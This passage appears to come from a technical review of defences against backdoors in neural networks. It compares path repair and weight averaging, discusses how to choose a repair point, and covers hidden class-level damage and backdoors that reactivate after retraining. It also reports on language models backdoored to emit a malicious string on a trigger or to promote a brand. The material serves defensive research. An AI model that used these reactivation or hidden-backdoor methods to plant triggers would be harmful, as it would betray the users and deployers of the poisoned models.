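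| Clean images | CIFAR-10, VGG (t = 0.1) | CIFAR-10, ResNet (t = 0.2) | SVHN, ResNet (t = 0.2) | SVHN, VGG (t = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88% / 1.1% | 87% / 0.6% | 96% / 2.5% | 95% / 2% |
| 1,000 | 83% / 0.8% | 83% / 1.2% | 94% / 3% | 93% / 6% |
| 500 | 80% / 1.5% | 80% / 1.3% | 93% / 3.6% | 91% / 2% |
| 250 | 77% / 3.3% | 77% / 2.3% | 89% / 4.3% | 87% / 9% |
| 50 | 63% / 2.5% | 67% / 5.3% | 82% / 16% | 75% / 22% |

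The two VGG networks for CIFAR-10 started with 85% and 87% clean accuracy, so repair with 2,500 images did not reduce it. With 50 images, or five per class, the error rate rose from about 14% to 37%. Li and colleagues describe a defender with 20 to 50 clean examples per class, or 200 to 500 images for a ten-class task. With that much data, path repair would lower the two networks' accuracy by roughly five to ten points.

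On CIFAR-10, having fewer images hurt accuracy far more than it hurt backdoor removal, but on SVHN both got worse at 50 images. This is possibly because house numbers are an easier task, so training fits 50 images quickly and $\theta$ barely changes after that. Path repair still worked much better on SVHN than fine-tuning on the same 50 images, which left an ASR of about 60% in both networks.

With 50 CIFAR-10 images, the alternatives to the path did worse. A new VGG network trained from scratch reached only 20% accuracy, so the path preserved much of what the endpoints had learned. Pruning followed by fine-tuning kept 81% accuracy but left an attack success rate of 82%. Training from scratch is a more serious alternative with 2,500 SVHN images. The ResNet trained this way reached 87% accuracy, compared with 96% for the path, and a network trained only on trusted images has no inherited backdoor.

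### Why the middle of the path is the least accurate

Zhao and colleagues usually found the worst model near $t = 0.5$ on their curves between untampered networks, however much data they used. They point out that this model is the farthest from both endpoints. But distance alone can't explain the result, because the error stayed almost flat along the curve that Garipov and colleagues trained between two distant networks.

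The amount of data probably matters more. The endpoints learned from the full training set, while $\theta$ learns from a small clean sample. At $t = 0.1$, $\theta$ makes up 18% of the mixture, but at $t = 0.5$ it makes up half. Training already gives points near $t = 0.5$ the largest influence on $\theta$, through the factor $2t(1-t)$, so the likely problem is overfitting, where the middle of the curve does well on the defender's images but less well on new ones. Overfitting would explain why the largest loss between untampered VGG networks fell from 10 points to 5 when the sample grew from 1,000 images to 2,500.

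Straight-line averaging of two models' weights has a related problem that more data cannot fix, because the averaging involves no training. *From Parameters to Feature Space* bounds how far the averaged model's features can stray from the average of the two models' features, and this bound is nearly three times as large at the midpoint as it is a tenth of the way from one model to the other. The paper therefore suggests choosing a mixture closer to one of the models. That helps a defender who knows which model is clean, but a defender who doesn't could choose a mixture closer to the backdoored model.

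### Choosing a point without the trigger

Zhao and colleagues report values of $t$ from 0.1 to 0.7. Across these values, the share of $\theta$ in the mixture ranges from 18% to 42%. They describe $t$ only as a selected index and give no rule that a defender could follow to choose it.

Deploying the most accurate model on the curve is a poor rule because accuracy tends to be highest near the endpoints, which are the backdoored models. Clean accuracy is also a poor way to rank models that are equally far from the endpoints. Li and colleagues merged two vision transformers for CIFAR-10, one with a BadNet backdoor and one with a WaNet backdoor. Plain averaging gave 98.7% clean accuracy and a BadNet ASR of 13.7%. DARE gave 98.8% and 83.3%, so a defender who chose by accuracy would have picked the model with six times the ASR.

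A more defensible rule is to set the lowest acceptable clean accuracy in advance and then move as far from the endpoints as that limit allows. Moving too far is a much less serious mistake than staying too close. If $t = 0.1$ would have been enough, choosing $t = 0.5$ loses a few points of accuracy when the defender has 2,500 images. If the attacker has prepared the path, $t = 0.1$ lies outside the repaired range and may leave the backdoor working. The midpoint, $t = 0.5$, was inside the repaired range in both cases.

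But using the midpoint of the path does not guarantee a repair. *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (2022) tested path repair on models that follow an object through a video. The endpoints were two backdoored trackers with different random starts, and the repaired model was the one at $t = 0.5$. Its precision on ordinary videos stayed between 82% and 84%. On videos with the trigger, where a repair should have raised precision, it was 25.5% with no clean data, 17.3% with 5% and 22.1% with 10%. A defender looking at the results on ordinary videos would have had no sign that the repair had failed. This is also one of the few tests with endpoints from separate starts, so the failure can't be explained by the second endpoint being a fine-tuned copy of the first.

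Even the accuracy limit is hard to apply with little data. For a model with 85% accuracy, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.7 percentage points with 2,500 test images, 2.3 with 250 and 5 with 50. Images used to train the curve give too high an estimate, so the defender has to set some aside for testing, which leaves fewer for the repair.

A defender with enough computing power could learn more by planting their own backdoors in similar models, repairing them, and seeing which values of $t$ work. This rehearsal measures ASR without the attacker's trigger, but only for the kinds of backdoor the defender thought of. The selection step in module switching takes less computation because it compares features on clean examples, and Li and colleagues report that it still picked models with a low ASR when they cut the examples from 50 per class to 20. They used it only to choose between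 switched models, so it is unknown whether it could also rank points on a curve.

Researchers can at least show how much the choice matters. *From Parameters to Feature Space* averages the ASR over the whole line between the backdoored merged model and the defender's partner:

$$\text{Path-ASR} = \int_0^1 \mathrm{ASR}(\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

A low Path-ASR suggests that many different mixtures would work, but the average can hide whether any of them is safe. If the ASR is 100% over the first fifth of the line and zero afterwards, Path-ASR is 20%, and a cautious defender can avoid the backdoor by choosing a point well past that fifth. If the ASR is 20% at every point, Path-ASR is also 20%, but no point is safe. The full curve is therefore more useful than Path-ASR alone.

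### Low ASR without a repair

A network can also have a low ASR because it has stopped working. The VGG network that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch on 50 images had a slightly lower ASR than the path-repaired network (2.1% against 2.5%), but its clean accuracy was also much lower (20% against 63%). In the extreme case, a network predicts the same class for every input, and its ASR is 100% if that class is the attacker's target and zero otherwise. Poor accuracy doesn't imply a low ASR, though. The VGG networks with random noise in their weights were about as inaccurate as the one trained from scratch, but the trigger still worked on them more than 90% of the time.

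The opposite misreading is to treat a high ASR as a failed repair. The next table gives the mean ASR over the five text attacks that Arora and colleagues tested. The last column is the share of the backdoor's effect that remains,

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{benign}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{benign}}}.$$

| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after averaging | ASR of a benign model | Remaining share |
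|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.0% | 23.1% | 18.4% | 6% |
| OLID | 96.8% | 50.5% | 42.4% | 15% |
| AG News | 91.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 1% |
| QNLI | 98.9% | 26.5% | 15.4% | 13% |

The repairs on OLID and QNLI are about equally good when ASR is measured relative to the benign model, although raw ASR is almost twice as high on OLID. The benign model's ASR is high on OLID because the target label is "not offensive" and offensive tweets are the minority. A classifier can miss many of them and still be right about 84% of the time, and each miss counts as a successful attack. The trigger can add to this by garbling the tweet. Even the benign model gave the attacker's label 58% of the time with the syntactic trigger, which rewrites the whole sentence.

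An ASR below the floor does not mean that a model is better than a benign one. DAN, a rival defence in the same comparison, had an ASR of 0% for two attacks on OLID, but it is designed to detect and filter out triggered inputs, so the figure measures detection rather than correct classification. A repaired classifier could also get below the floor by assigning the target label less readily to any input, which would reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs for which that label is correct.

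Robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true labels, helps separate these cases. In a task with two classes, it adds no information beyond ASR, because every triggered input that escapes the attacker's label gets the correct one. With more classes, a model can avoid the attacker's label and still be wrong. If a repaired model gives the attacker's label to 20 of 1,000 triggered images, the true label to 300 and some other label to 680, its ASR is only 2%, but the trigger still makes it misclassify most of the images.

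Zhao and colleagues found that, away from the endpoints of their curves, the error on triggered images followed roughly the same course as the error on clean ones, so the repair did restore the correct labels. The evidence for averaging with a specially trained partner is more mixed. After LFPM repaired the merged CLIP model with the LoBAM backdoor, the ASR on the targeted car task was only 3.8%. *From Parameters to Feature Space* reports that the same trigger still changed half of the repaired model's predictions on traffic signs. It changed only 21% of a separate traffic-sign model's predictions, so the trigger's ordinary disruption of the image accounts for less than half of the changes in the repaired model.

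### Damage that the overall accuracy hides

Overall clean accuracy can hide a large drop in a single class. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the accuracy of each class before and after repair. In one example on CIFAR-100, a repair reduced the ASR of an input-aware backdoor to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but one class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of three repetitions.

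The arithmetic is simple. If $R_c$ is the change in accuracy for class $c$ and $w_c$ is that class's share of the test set, the overall change is

$$\Delta A = \sum_c w_c R_c.$$

With 100 equally common classes, a 25-point drop in one class's accuracy lowers overall accuracy by only a quarter of a point, which small gains in other classes easily offset. Song and colleagues therefore propose reporting the largest loss in any class and a summary of the worst losses. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so some class will always look worse by chance, but probably not by 25 points three times in a row.

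Song and colleagues cite earlier work by Hsieh and colleagues in which removing a backdoor mainly damaged the attacker's target class. In their own tests, the damage extended to other classes, and different repairs harmed different classes, so a defender can't just check one class known to be fragile. D3, the repair in the example, pushes the model away from its backdoored weights. Path repair also moves the model a long way in weight space, which makes similar losses plausible, but Song and colleagues did not test path repair or averaging.

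A defender can check for this kind of damage more easily than for a backdoor, because the check needs no trigger. With 50 clean examples per class, the standard error for a class with 85% accuracy is about 5 points, so a 25-point loss would stand out. With five examples per class, the standard error is about 16 points, and the same loss could be due to chance.

### Backdoors that come back

A low ASR shows that the trigger no longer works, but the changes behind it may still be in the weights. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested this by retraining repaired image classifiers for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. There were less than 1% as many triggered images as in the original poisoned data, which means fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning.

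That is too little to teach a clean network the backdoor, but the repaired networks recovered it quickly. Models repaired by ANP, which prunes suspicious units, regained an average ASR of about 82%, and those repaired by FST, a form of fine-tuning, regained about 85%. The repair lasted when Min and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored model on images with the real trigger and the correct labels. After retraining, the ASR of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 rose only from 1.3% to 2.2%. A defender would need the trigger to do this, but the result shows that lasting removal is possible.

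Attackers can rarely retrain a model that somebody else has deployed, so Min and colleagues also trained a small network to add a faint, image-specific pattern to triggered images, to make the repaired model respond as the retrained one did. This raised the ASR by 66 points on average. Most of the increase seems to come from the old backdoor, because they penalised patterns that fooled the model repaired with the real trigger, and the resulting patterns had little effect on clean models.

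Repaired networks need to be compared with clean ones because any image classifier can be fooled by a carefully chosen pattern. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, searched for small changes to the original trigger that would make it work again. On a ResNet for CIFAR-10, six defences had left a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 17%. The modified triggers raised it to 94%, but the same search against clean networks reached 85%. Over four combinations of network and dataset, the average ASR was 79% for repaired networks and 62% for clean ones. The repaired networks were more vulnerable, but the clean-network baseline was also high.

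Zhu and colleagues have separate evidence that some of the backdoor remains after repair. They compared how the backdoor's units responded to triggered images in the original, repaired and clean models. In repaired models, the units often still responded much as they had before the repair, even when the ASR was close to zero. This was especially clear for FST.

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) later applied a reactivation attack to three repair methods on German traffic signs, and the results show why robust accuracy matters here too. One method, SAU, was better at keeping reactivated images out of the attacker's class, but the methods differed little in how often those images received their correct label, so SAU mostly replaced targeted errors with other errors.

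Neither Min and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tested averaged or path-repaired models, but there are reasons to expect such models to do badly. Min and colleagues measured the ASR along the straight line from each repaired model back to the backdoored one. For the ordinary repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. For the repair that used the real trigger, the ASR stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored model's share exceeded 80%.

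An averaged model always lies on such a line, between the suspect and the mean of its partners. In the toy calculation for film reviews, the backdoor works once its share exceeds 0.4. An average of three models already contains a third of the backdoor, so retraining would have to restore only another 7% of its original strength. That figure is 23% for an average of six models and 40% for a clean model. Adding partners would then help even after the ASR has reached the floor, because less of the backdoor would remain for later training to build on.

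Path repair at $t = 0.1$ looks fragile for a similar reason. That model has moved only 18% of the way from the backdoored endpoint towards $\theta$, and the ASR rises from 1.1% to over 99% between it and the endpoint. A point nearer the middle of the curve would probably be harder to push back to the endpoint, which is another reason not to choose $t$ by clean accuracy alone. Retraining models from several points on the same curve would test this.

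Min and colleagues also propose a defence, PAM, the rival to LFPM mentioned above. The defender first uses an existing method to reconstruct an approximate trigger and makes triggered images with correct labels. At each training step, the defender temporarily moves the model's weights a short distance back towards the backdoored weights, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the current model. This trains the model to give correct labels even when its weights are somewhat closer to the backdoored ones. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, PAM lowered clean accuracy by about two points, and retraining raised the ASR only from 2.2% to 4.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR rose from 1.6% to 7.5%. The defender sets the length of the backward step by increasing it until clean accuracy falls to a chosen minimum, much like the rule suggested above for $t$.

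An attacker can also hide a backdoor so that it returns later. In *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024), fine-tuning revived one such backdoor to an attack success rate of 85% in a ResNet-18 and 49% in a VGG16. Path repair with a single suspect model begins by fine-tuning a copy of that model to get a cleaner endpoint, and this step could revive the backdoor.

### General ability in language models

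A classifier does one task, but people use a language model for many, and no single accuracy figure covers them all. Arora and colleagues measured performance on some of these tasks for the model that produced a malicious string in response to a trigger phrase, a benign model, and the average of the two. They used four general benchmarks, none of which contained the trigger.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Benign | Backdoored | Average of the two |
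|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | working out what a pronoun refers to | 56.4 | 54.9 | 55.7 |
| PIQA | everyday physical reasoning | 72.5 | 67.4 | 70.4 |
| LAMBADA | predicting the last word of a passage | 61.8 | 50.0 | 55.5 |
| ARC-Easy | school science questions | 57.0 | 45.3 | 53.0 |

The averaged model scored between 0.7 and 6.3 points below the benign model on the four benchmarks. The loss seems to come from mixing in a weaker model, not from averaging the weights. The mean score was 61.9 for the benign model and 54.4 for the backdoored one, and the averaged model scored 58.7, slightly above the midpoint of 58.2. If the defender had known which model was benign, using it alone would have given better scores on every benchmark and avoided the backdoor.

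A second test gave a similar result. The attacker had trained a model to mention McDonald's more often, and it did so in 3.4% of responses, compared with 0.1% for a benign model. Averaging the two models reduced the rate to 0.2%. The averaged model's text had a perplexity of 3.9, between the benign model's 3.6 and the backdoored model's 4.1, and its coherence score was almost the same as the benign model's.

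Both tests averaged only two models, and the benchmarks consist mostly of short questions with fixed answers. They give little idea of how well a merged model does longer work, such as writing code or following complicated instructions, where small errors can accumulate. Merges of different specialist models can also lose much more, as those in *Altair-Nidhogg* did at a low scale factor. A defender can measure such losses without knowing the trigger by running the same tasks on each original model and the merged one, including the tasks they need the model for.
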